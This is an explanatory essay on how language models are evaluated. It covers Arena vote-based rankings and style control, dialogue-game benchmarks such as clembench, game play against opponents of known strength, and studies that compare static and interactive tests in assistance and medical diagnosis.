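People may vote for a longer or better-formatted answer even when its content is no better. Style control tries to separate the two by estimating how much these features affect votes. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds terms for style to the same calculation that produces the ratings. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

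ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ*z*,

where P is the probability that A wins, the βs are the strengths of the two models on a different scale (one unit equals about 174 rating points), *z* measures how much longer A's answer is and γ is the effect of length on votes. The program estimates γ and all the model strengths together. If γ is above zero, a model that wins partly by writing more gets a lower rating than it would without the correction.

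To calculate *z*, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then puts the result on a standard scale. It measures length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. Before scaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Three more terms cover headers, bold text and lists.

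Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual, being longer by that amount added about 43 rating points, enough to win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Without length in the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

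The correction changed the ranking considerably, though the leader stayed the same. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later tried correcting for emojis and tone as well, using a language model to classify the tone. This lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers won 64% of battles against neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask the models to insult them.

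Arena announced in August 2025 that its search ranking would not use style control for now, so style control now appears to be the default for the text ranking. If so, the expected shares in the table above apply to answers of similar length and formatting, though real answers often differ in both.

The method can only remove the effect of features that somebody has measured. If flattery or a confident tone sways voters and the calculation has no term for it, the advantage stays in the model's rating. The method can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If the calculation attributes the extra votes to length, the model's rating ends up too low.

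One way to investigate this is to compare different answers by the same model, so that the model's general quality can't explain the result. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a voting site backed by the French government. Researchers could get stronger evidence from a randomised experiment that shows some people an answer with headings and bold text and others the same answer without them. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials. But no correction for style would help the patient if both explanations were the same length and the more fluent one was wrong.

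### Whether voters notice errors

Chiang and colleagues checked their voters' judgments by giving 160 battles to Berkeley graduate students, who used a search engine to check the answers and spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B in half of the battles and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the other half. The original voters agreed with individual students on 73% to 83% of the battles. The students agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

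These mistakes made the stronger model look less dominant but did not reverse the result. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the original votes, and 89% and 87% of the two students' votes. Its lead was about 250 rating points with the public and 330 to 370 with the students. Random mistakes always shrink a lead without reversing it, because they pull every result towards 50%. The best defence of votes by people who don't check facts is that, with enough votes, the better model still comes out ahead.

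The defence fails if the mistakes favour one model. Suppose careful voters prefer A to B by 52% to 48%, about the margin between first and third place in November. If a tenth of voters believe B's confident errors and always vote for B, A's share falls to 0.9 × 52%, or about 47%, and B moves ahead. More votes would only make the wrong order look more certain. The student experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead of its opponents.

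Later studies suggest this risk is real. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities helped language models judge facts better, but made no significant difference for crowd workers. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, compared users' votes with the judgement of three experts on 100 battles. Excluding ties, users and experts agreed on 68%, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. The study treats the preferred answer as the one that suited the user, without assuming it was correct.

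*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) looked at 50 conversations in detail. Most were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, where there was little to check. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. In this tiny sample, votes suited most of what people asked but were unreliable on some of the questions where a wrong answer could do harm.

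Simple attention checks don't solve this. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days, both online and at a conference on language models. The site included comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 tests. It also discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. These precautions catch people who click at random, but a careful reader could pass them all and still believe a false claim about edema.

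Another solution is to ask people who know the subject. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes on questions about scientific literature, many of them from researchers, and found that experts tended to reach similar judgements even on partly subjective questions. Arena has had an "Expert" ranking since November 2025, but it selects prompts rather than voters, taking the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. Its medical ranking also selects prompts, by subject, so it could include the patient's question about her ankles and her vote on an answer she couldn't check.

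### Who votes

Arena's voters choose to take part and may want different things from a model than other people do. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English. They also warned that questions typed into a public chat site may differ from those that come up in specialised work, and that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

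The company now more confidently presents its mixture of voters as a strength. Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users from around the world, and argues that good evaluation should reflect "not just expert opinion". LMArena added that its voters include specialists whom data-labelling firms couldn't hire. The company gives no figures for either claim, and collecting millions of votes makes a rating more precise without making the voters more typical.

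How much it matters that hobbyists cast most of the votes depends on whether other people would choose differently. If hospital patients prefer the same explanations as hobbyists, it makes no difference. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting a panel that matches the population in traits such as age and education, and comparing its ranking with Arena's.

Voting sites with other users are a weaker but useful check. Compar:IA collects French votes, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a site built into a chat application. After a vote, the application encourages the user to continue with the winning model, which gives people a practical reason to choose well. Scale AI also corrects for length, formatting and loading time, since people may vote for an answer because it loaded quickly.

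### Different tastes in one ranking

A model can win 52% of the votes against another because everybody finds the two almost equally good and chooses more or less at random, or because 52% of people strongly prefer it and 48% strongly prefer the other. The Bradley–Terry rating is the same in both cases, but in the second, the higher-rated model would be the wrong choice for nearly half the users.

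Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined how well the overall ranking fits individuals. From a public set of Arena votes by 13,383 people, they selected the 115 users with at least 25 battles. These users asked an average of 59 different questions each, and the data covered 20 models. They calculated a separate ranking for each user and compared it with the overall one, leaving out any model the user hadn't encountered.

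Gârbacea and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo ratings from the same votes, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. The figures don't support such a strong conclusion, which would seriously weaken the case for voting.

The main problem is that each ranking rests on very few votes. Every battle involves two models, so a user with 59 battles sees each of the 20 models about six times, and a user with 25 battles sees each one two or three times. A win rate from six battles has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/6), or about 20 percentage points. That is roughly 140 points on Arena's scale, and for the user with 25 battles the error is about 220 points.

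Now suppose that all the users had exactly the same tastes, and that the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. The correlation between one user's ratings and the true ones would then be about

100/√(100² + 140²) ≈ 0.58

with 59 battles, and 0.41 with 25. If the models differed twice as much, the figures would be 0.82 and 0.67. This is a rough calculation, since it ignores uneven match-ups and the difference between ratings and ranks. Even so, it shows that noise alone could push the correlation far below 1. Depending on how much the models really differed, it could account for some or nearly all of the shortfall in the Elo result.

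But noise of this size doesn't explain a correlation of 0.04. The method is the more likely cause. If a user sees a model twice and prefers it both times, the Bradley–Terry calculation has no best rating for it, because a higher rating always fits the votes better. The model's rank then depends on where the program stops. A model of average strength has a one-in-four chance of winning or losing all of its first three battles, so this must have happened often. Elo avoids the problem because one battle can move a rating by at most 32 points in the version the team used.

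Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that the gap arises because Bradley–Terry ratings are more sensitive to personal taste, while Elo smooths ratings towards the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings start at the same value for every model and depend only on that user's votes, so other users' votes can't pull them towards the overall ranking. If users shared no common order, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero.

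The team used significance tests to check whether the correlations differ from zero, both on average and for each user, and whether the two rating methods give different results. None of these tests estimates how high the correlations would be if everyone had the same tastes and cast so few votes. Researchers could estimate this by randomly assigning the same votes to 115 simulated users, keeping the number of battles per user the same, and recalculating the correlations. If the simulated users also averaged about 0.43 by Elo, the team's result would be no evidence of personal taste, whereas an average of 0.7 would make it strong evidence.

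One result in the study does point to real differences. A program given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than the average of other users' ratings did. For Bradley–Terry ratings, the improvement was 12%. But the test covered only 18 users, and the team chose the program's design by its performance on those same 18, so the real gains are probably smaller.

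Tastes probably differ, but there may be a manageable number of them. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people recruited online compared pairs of answers from Arena and picked reasons for preferring one. Twenty-one kinds of preference covered more than 90% of their reasons. A voting site could in principle ask voters for their reasons and publish separate rankings for, say, those who want brevity and those who want detail.

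So far, Arena has divided its votes by subject instead. It has rankings for eight occupational fields, and the one for software and IT services had 3,086,586 votes by 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led there too, by a single point. This ranking can show a programmer which model other people prefer for programming questions, but it doesn't separate the votes of programmers who want a few lines of code from those of programmers who want every line explained.

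## The case for interactive play

People mostly use language to get something done with someone else, and whether a sentence works depends on how the other person takes it. The case for interaction-based evaluation is that a test of language use should therefore also have a goal and a partner. For example, if a patient asks a model what *edema* means, she might respond to its answer with "So is it my heart?", and the model then has to work out what is worrying her and explain again.

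Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, develops the argument by comparing people with programs. A student who sits a language exam already uses language every day, so the exam only has to measure something specialised, such as academic reading. A program has no such background, so even if it passes the same exam, we still don't know how it would cope with an ordinary conversation.

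Schlangen imagines a household robot that helps someone put furniture together. The person sends it to fetch a box cutter from a drawer in the other room, and it calls back to ask which drawer, since the cutter isn't in the one with the tools. The robot shows that it understands by fetching the right object, or by asking a useful question when the request is unclear. A fixed set of questions can't capture this, because the answer to one question doesn't affect the next.

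But a real household would make a poor test, because the robot might fail because of its hands and no two furniture assembly sessions are alike. Schlangen therefore proposes dialogue games, constructed activities with a clear beginning and end in which players try to reach a set goal, mainly by producing and understanding language. The conversation can vary within the rules, but the rules, goal and scoring stay the same for every model. The tester can also limit how much outside knowledge a game requires, so that a model doesn't fail a test of conversation because it lacks some fact.

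Schlangen also wants a reason to believe that each game measures what it should. He divides language understanding into several kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of word meanings, of the current situation and of what other people believe and want. He also includes processes such as checking that both sides have understood each other. A designer can then choose games that depend on particular kinds of knowledge or processes. For example, Taboo depends heavily on word meanings, while another game requires a model to report at intervals what its partner already knows. This gives the games some claim to construct validity, but only for people who accept Schlangen's account of understanding.

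### A game of Taboo, move by move

In the lecture slides *Understanding Understanding*, Schlangen (2024) lists the parts of a game: prompt templates, rules for reading the replies, and rules for when the game ends. Schlangen and colleagues reproduce an episode that shows all three, with Llama-3.3-70B playing both roles and *winter* as the target word.

The game master first sent the describer the rules. Each reply had to start with "CLUE:" and could not contain *winter*, any part or form of it, or the related words *cold*, *snow* and *season*. The prompt also included an instruction to keep clues brief because time was short. The describer answered, "CLUE: Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures."

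The game master first checked that the reply started correctly and contained no forbidden word. It then added the labelled clue to the end of a separate prompt for the guesser. The prompt allowed three tries and required each answer to be "GUESS:" followed by a single word. It did not include the target word or the forbidden list, so the second copy of the model had only the clue to work from. The guesser replied, "GUESS: Winter". The game master matched this to the target, ignoring capitalization, and ended the episode as a success.

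*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the scoring rule. A correct guess on try *t* earns 100/*t*, so the *winter* episode earned 100. If the guesser had first said "December", the game master would have asked the describer for another clue, and a correct second guess would have earned 50. A correct third guess earns 33, and three wrong guesses earn 0.

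The episode could also have ended without a score. In one of the 2023 games, the describer forgot to write "CLUE:" and the game master aborted the episode at once. Using a forbidden word has the same effect. Some other games give the player another chance. In one version of Wordle, where the player must find a hidden five-letter word, the game master answers a six-letter guess by repeating the rule and asking for a new word.

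### From episodes to a clemscore

Losing and aborting therefore count differently. A lost game lowers the average quality of play, while an aborted game lowers the share of episodes that the model played to the end. The clemscore combines the two:

clemscore = (mean percentage played × mean quality)/100.

The program calculates both figures for each game, counting only finished episodes towards quality. It then averages each figure across all games and multiplies the two averages.

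A model that finishes 90% of its episodes with a quality of 60 scores 90 × 60/100 = 54. A model that finishes 60% with a quality of 90 also scores 54. The first model usually follows the rules but plays only moderately well, so its developers should look at its reasoning or vocabulary. The second plays very well when it finishes but breaks a rule in four episodes out of ten, which clearer formatting instructions might fix.

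Something like this happened in the drawing game, in which one player describes a pattern on a grid and the other tries to reproduce it. GPT-3.5 finished 97.5% of its episodes, with a quality score of 60, while GPT-4 finished 77.5%, with a score of 89. Chalamalasetti and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that GPT-4 tended to write several turns' instructions in one message, though the rules required one at a time.

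Quality scores can be misleading when a model finishes few episodes. Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, had a perfect 100 for quality in Taboo but had finished only three of 59 episodes. Multiplying quality by the share of episodes played corrects for this within a single game. The correction is weaker across games because both measures are averaged before they are multiplied. Suppose a model finishes every episode of one game with a quality of 20, and a fifth of the episodes of another with a quality of 100. Each game on its own would score 20, but the average share played is 60% and the average quality is 60, so the clemscore is 36. The total is therefore best read alongside the results for each game.

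### New instances without reference answers

A new instance of Taboo needs only a target word and some forbidden words, since nobody has to write an ideal clue, and finding these words can be mostly automated. For the first version of Taboo, Chalamalasetti and colleagues sorted English words into three groups by how common they were, drew 20 targets from each group and took related words from an online thesaurus. Grouping the words by frequency also let them vary the difficulty. When GPT-3.5 played with itself, its quality score was 87 on the common words and 57 on the rare ones.

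In the drawing game, the program can generate the whole instance by filling in cells on an empty grid. This pattern is the target, and the program compares it with the second player's grid using the F1 score, which combines the share of the player's filled cells that are correct with the share of target cells that the player filled. If the target has five filled cells and the player fills four of them plus one wrong cell, both shares are 80%, and so is the F1 score. The program scores only the grid, so the describer can go cell by cell or just say "a large T".

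Some preparation still takes human effort. Schlangen and colleagues note that Taboo's word lists need some manual work once the existing supply runs out. They estimate that a simple new game takes two to three hours to program. More ambitious games take longer, and somebody has to check that they work.

### Nine models in 30 languages

Because the program scores outcomes instead of comparing wording, the same games can run in other languages. In August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues tested nine models on 14 games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. Each model played 400 episodes in each language, or 380 in Chinese, because Wordle's five-letter words don't work there. The total was about 108,000 episodes, all in self-play.

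GPT-5.2 translated the prompts, the rules for reading replies and the game master's messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked that these still matched, since a translated prompt might specify one label while the program looks for another. Neither model was among those tested. Native speakers checked the translations for six of the languages. For Taboo, the team drew targets and forbidden words from ConceptNet, a public database of related words in many languages.

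These are the averages over the 30 languages, with each model's lowest score in an official EU language:

| Model | Played | Quality | Clemscore | Lowest EU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 91.8 | 88.8 | 74.1 (Romanian) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.2% | 87.5 | 78.9 | 70.0 (Spanish) |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.0% | 71.0 | 62.6 | 40.5 (Irish) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 68.5 | 58.5 | 37.8 (Irish) |
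| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 82.4% | 63.9 | 53.0 | 30.4 (Irish) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 80.7% | 61.8 | 50.3 | 16.9 (Irish) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 82.7% | 56.6 | 46.9 | 32.4 (Irish) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 67.1% | 59.3 | 40.5 | 12.3 (Maltese) |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 47.7% | 32.9 | 16.0 | 2.3 (Maltese) |

The two commercial models at the top beat all seven open-weight models in every official EU language. GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese (92.0) as in English (91.8), while every open-weight model had its worst EU result in Irish or Maltese. Size doesn't explain the order, since Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters and came behind two much smaller models. Its quality was higher than Qwen3.6's, but it finished far fewer episodes.

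Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, with some randomness in the models' replies, and don't estimate how much the scores would vary between runs. They warn against drawing conclusions from small differences in score. Some games also had few episodes. The negotiation game Deal or No Deal had ten per language, but it counts as much toward the clemscore as a map game that had 50.

The study has no human scores either. The models averaged only 39 on the three vocabulary games, and without native speakers' results we can't tell how much of that low score is due to the games' difficulty. Schlangen and colleagues do report human scores for the first English games, from an earlier study in which people played 10 to 15 episodes of each. The players' quality scores were 72 in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95.2 in the drawing game and 100 in a game about picking out a described grid, averaging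 87. The best model on the leaderboard in mid-2025, o3-mini, averaged 82 on the same games.

People have probably lost that lead since. In the August 2026 study, GPT-5.4 scored 64, 95, 100 and 100 on these four games in English, for an average of 90, even with aborted episodes counted against it. The comparison is loose because the instances may have differed and the human sample was small, but it suggests Wordle is the only one of the four where people might still be ahead.

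### When a score measures the protocol

The game master checks whether an explanation begins with "CLUE:", though this wouldn't matter to a patient. A model's score can therefore depend on both how well it communicates and how closely it follows the protocol.

In early results, GPT-3 finished 29% of its Taboo episodes and its successor GPT-3.5 finished 69%, but the quality of the finished games was about the same, at 76 and 72. Chalamalasetti and colleagues think the two models had similar knowledge of words, and that GPT-3.5 finished more games because its developers had trained it further to follow instructions.

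The protocol probably also explains GPT-5.4's poor result in Romanian. Its quality there was 90.6, close to its usual level, but it finished only 82% of its episodes. In the game about picking out a grid, it scored 13 in Romanian and 100 in English. Apertus, by far the weakest model overall, scored 100 on the same game in Romanian. Apertus is unlikely to understand Romanian that much better, so GPT-5.4 probably worded its replies in a way that didn't match the translated rules. Hakimov and colleagues say that a few combinations of game and language had almost no finished episodes, which they attribute to parsing (how the program reads replies).

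Scores on Clean Up, a game in which two players have to move objects to the right places, suggest a different kind of fault. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 94 in 28 languages, but none of the nine models scored above 5 in Spanish or Portuguese. Aborted episodes can't be the reason, because GPT-5.4 finished over 99% of its episodes in both languages. The most likely explanation is an error in the translated game, although Hakimov and colleagues don't discuss it.

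This affects one of their conclusions. They point out that models did better in Serbian (55.8) than in Spanish (54.5), and better in Croatian (56.9) than in Portuguese (54.5), even though the web has far more Spanish and Portuguese text. If the models had done as well on Clean Up in Spanish and Portuguese as they did in Croatian, both averages would rise by about three points and both comparisons would reverse.

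Defenders of the games can reply that following a protocol is a useful skill in itself, because software that uses a model has to be able to read its replies. The clembench results also give the share of finished episodes separately from quality, so anyone who cares only about the play can look at the quality score. The game-by-game scores make the errors in Romanian and Spanish visible. A fairer protocol would tell the model what was wrong with its reply and let it try again before aborting the episode.

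### Playing with a copy of oneself

In self-play, both players learned from the same text, so a clue from one may work for the other but for nobody else. The players also share a single score, which doesn't show which role was played badly.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues looked into this by pairing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in Taboo. The last column multiplies the share played by quality, as the clemscore does:

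| Describer | Guesser | Played | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94.9% | 76.2 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 93.6 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 72.0 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 69.5% | 62.6 | 44 |

The describer clearly mattered. Having GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 give the clues raised the combined score by 12 points when GPT-3.5 was guessing and by 29 points when GPT-4 was guessing. When GPT-3.5 gave the clues, GPT-4's quality score as guesser was 9 points lower than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may have found its own clues easier to follow, but the gap could easily be chance, because each score comes from only 41 finished episodes and the standard error of the difference is about 10 points.

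Mixed pairs like these can separate the roles, but the number of tests grows quickly. Nine models in self-play make nine pairs, while having every model describe to every model makes 81. Giving all the models the same partner requires fewer tests, but the results then depend on that partner's peculiarities.

People can also take one of the roles, because the current version of clembench connects to a chat program that lets a person play against or alongside a model. This would be the most convincing test for the patient's purposes, since a describer that gets 50 members of the public to guess *edema* can't be relying on clues that only its own copy would understand. It would also be less replicable than self-play, because the next 50 people might guess differently.

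### Opponents of known strength

In a competitive game, the opponent tries to make the model fail, and beating a weak opponent means little. One solution is to have models play each other and convert the results into ratings, which the Bradley–Terry formula can do just as it does for votes. But these ratings only compare the models with one another, so the top-rated model may still play badly.

Testers can avoid this by adding opponents whose strength they can describe independently. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) does so with a test framework called PlyBench. Its weakest opponent picks moves at random. A stronger one plays out thousands of continuations before each move and chooses the most promising move, so it plays well but can make mistakes. In the simplest games, a third opponent plays perfectly.

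GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four against the random player and won them all. Each then played ten against the search program and lost them all, making only about ten moves per game on average. The wins alone might have suggested that the models were excellent players. Ten games per pairing give only a rough estimate, so a model that won none could still have a true win rate of up to 28%, and newer models may do better. Even so, the two results together show that the models play better than the random player and worse than the search program, which neither result would show alone.

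For tic-tac-toe and Nim, Rada and Lisý could also score individual moves. A program works out the best moves in the current position and checks whether the model chose one of them. This is like an answer key, except that the program calculates the answers for whatever position the model has reached. Against perfect opponents in tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano chose a best move 88% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 99.5% of the time.

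Models have probably read a lot about tic-tac-toe, so good play could come from memory. To test this, Rada and Lisý disguised the game. In one version, the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe without the board, because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a harder version, every number is five higher and the target is 30. GPT-5 nano's rate of choosing a best move fell to 78.5% in that version, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose one 99% of the time, even though it mentioned tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of the available summaries of its reasoning. Some models can evidently play the game without relying on its familiar form, but they may still recognise it without saying so.

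### Games with hidden rules

A more thorough way to rule out memory is to invent games that nobody has played and not explain how they work. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) introduces 20 such games in text form. In one, the player wants a promotion and has to steal a colleague's lunch to get it, since working hard doesn't help. The model sees the situation and a list of possible actions, chooses an action and reads what happens. It gets a score at the end of the episode, then plays again. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability with visual puzzles.

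Each model plays a game for five episodes, or ten if the game is especially hard, and can use what it learned in earlier episodes. The sequence runs three times from scratch. Li and colleagues scale the scores so that 100 is the best result they could prove or estimate. They report the highest score in each sequence, the average over all episodes and the learning gain, which is the difference in score between late and early episodes.

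Half of the games change their surface details between episodes but keep the underlying rule. In one, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. The menu changes each time. In several episodes, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish listed, although the king had both accepted and refused dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 identified the features that the accepted dishes shared and looked for them on the new menus.

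A control condition supports the claim that the benchmark measures learning. When Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 kept no record of earlier episodes, their learning gains were −5.1 and +0.3. When they could read the full history, the gains were +11.4 and +16.9. If the scores had risen only because later episodes were easier, they should have risen in both conditions.

Li and colleagues also had college students play, with between 21 and 30 people on each game:

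| Player | Highest score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher scores than any model. However, these human scores don't describe one person. They are the best among 21 to 30 students, chosen separately for each game, whereas a model's figure averages the best scores from its three attempts. Choosing the best of 25 attempts would have raised the models' scores too. The average student did far worse than the leading models, and even the best students had lower average scores across their episodes. The models did have the advantage of being able to write programs to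 analyse the feedback, which the students could not do.

The students also seem to have approached the games differently from Claude Opus 5. After a disappointing episode, the three best students on each game set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 5 under six methods of using its experience. The students also repeated fewer of their earlier actions. These figures cover only the games that stay the same between episodes, and the students' figure comes from 39 setbacks, so the difference could be partly chance.

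The table names Claude Code and OpenCode because a model needs a program around it, called a harness, to keep records, run calculations and send its moves to the game. The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model, so a score on this kind of test reflects both. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.8 in Claude Code but 74.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6-SOL scored 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

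### From games to work

The hardest objection is that being good at games may be weak evidence of being good at anything else. Schlangen himself recalls SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s that could discuss and move blocks in a small simulated world. It seemed to understand language remarkably well, but only because its world contained almost nothing to misunderstand. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1985 that the blocks world bore little resemblance to a real playroom.

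Losing at a game also doesn't reliably show that a model is weak at other tasks. The models that lost every Connect Four game to a search program belong to a generation that could already solve competition mathematics and work on large pieces of software.

Schlangen replies that a game has to keep the difficulty that matters in real life and leave out the rest. His definition of a dialogue game is wide enough to include booking a train ticket, so designers can move step by step from word games towards practical tasks. For the patient's question, a suitable game might give the model a simulated patient who has misunderstood a letter. The model would succeed only if the patient could afterwards say what the letter means and what to do next. It would therefore have to find out what the patient has misunderstood, a difficulty that Taboo largely leaves out.

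An experiment could test whether success in that game carries over to real patients. Researchers could rank several models by the game, have each explain real letters to real patients, and test what the patients understood. If the game predicted the results better than a medical exam or a popular vote did, that would be strong evidence for the game. Agreement with existing rankings can't replace such an experiment. Hakimov and colleagues found that game rankings only partly matched those from votes and exams. This could mean that games measure something valuable that the other tests miss, or that they measure something less important.

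## Which abilities each approach reveals

Supporters of interactive tests think that fixed questions miss some abilities, such as finding out what a patient is really worried about. A sceptic could reply that conversations test the same knowledge and reasoning and only add more chances for error. Both views predict lower scores in conversation, so lower scores alone don't show which is right. Comparing how models rank on the two kinds of test is more informative. If interaction only adds noise or difficulty, the models that do best on fixed questions should usually stay ahead in conversation, but if it also requires other abilities, some of them should fall behind.

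### The same tasks, fixed and live

The most direct evidence comes from studies that keep the task the same and change the format. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) does this with 120 everyday tasks in simulated homes and workplaces. The tested model acts as an assistant in a pair of smart glasses, so it sees what the wearer sees but can help only by talking. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the wearer and follows the assistant's instructions. A program then checks whether every object is where it should be. The wearer completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without an assistant.

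For the static version, the team stopped each recording just before the assistant had to speak and asked the models one question about it. In one task, the wearer says that some dough is ready and will go straight into the oven. The question is whether the assistant should interrupt. It should, because the dough needs a shallow cut first. An LLM judge compared the models' answers with reference answers.

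Eight models took both versions. These are their average success rates, with 20 tasks in each category:

| Category | What the assistant must do | Static | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | lead the wearer through a job step by step | 44% | 13% |
| Planning | schedule a job within limits | 48% | 19% |
| Accessibility | help a wearer who can't see | 53% | 31% |
| Decision | help with a choice | 65% | 61% |
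| Prevention | warn before a mistake | 68% | 28% |
| Finding | locate things seen earlier | 47% | 26% |
| All | | 54% | 30% |

Much of the fall in scores could come from the length of the live tasks. A static Guidance question may cover only the next step, while the live task requires the whole job, such as putting away 14 chemical bottles and clearing up broken glass. A model that gives the right instruction 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time, even if the live task tested no new ability. Scores hardly fell on Decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgement in both versions.

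The kinds of mistakes models make also support the sceptic's view. Wang and colleagues traced each failed task back to its first serious error. In 70% to 86% of cases, depending on which model they tested, it had misread the scene or lost track of events. Fixed questions about pictures and videos can test whether a model understands a scene and keeps track of events.

The Prevention result is harder to explain this way. A model given a static question about whether to interrupt learns from the question that something may be wrong, while a live assistant has to notice the problem and speak up unprompted. A fixed test could come closer to live conditions by including many harmless moments and letting the model stay silent, but this one did not.

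Claude Fable 5.1 came first in both versions, but the order of the other models changed somewhat. Claude Opus 4.8 came last in the static version with 39%, behind GPT-5.6 Luna (51%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (52%), but beat both by about eight points in the live version. With 120 tasks, each score has a standard error of around four points, so this reversal is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Having to ask for the evidence

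*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) reports clearer reversals in medical diagnosis. The researchers took 1,000 cases from five medical datasets and broke each record into single facts. In the static condition, the model received all the facts and named a diagnosis. In the interactive condition, it had up to 16 turns to question a simulated patient or request tests. The researchers recorded how many of the facts it uncovered and whether its diagnosis was correct.

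Across ten models, the success rate fell from an average of 53% to 33%. These are the figures for seven of them, averaged over the five datasets:

| Model | Right with all facts given | Right when it had to ask | Facts uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
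| Meditron3-8B | 37.9% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 22.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 26.5% | 53.0% |

Some fall in success rate was unavoidable because the patient revealed at most two facts per answer, while the records in one dataset held more than 40 on average. Even a good questioner would usually have had less information. The prompts also differed, since only the static one told models to reason before answering. When GPT-5 mini had to reason before each step of the conversation, its success rate rose from 40.7% to 46.4%, still far below 74.9%.

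Neither point explains why the models' ranking changed. GPT-5 mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 when it had all the facts but lost to both when it had to ask for them. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on clinical data, was two points ahead of Llama on complete cases but almost 14 points behind in conversation. On 1,000 cases, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A hospital that used an exam to choose between these two models would probably have picked the one that was worse at asking questions.

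Long and colleagues then divided the work between two models. One asked the questions, while the other organised the answers, proposed a diagnosis and requested more questions if the evidence was too thin. GPT-5 mini got 51.5% of diagnoses right when it did both jobs. Accuracy rose to 58.2% when the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5 mini did the rest, but was only 27.1% when they swapped jobs. This is strong evidence that asking and reasoning are partly separate abilities, because the result improved when a model that was poor at diagnosis asked the questions.

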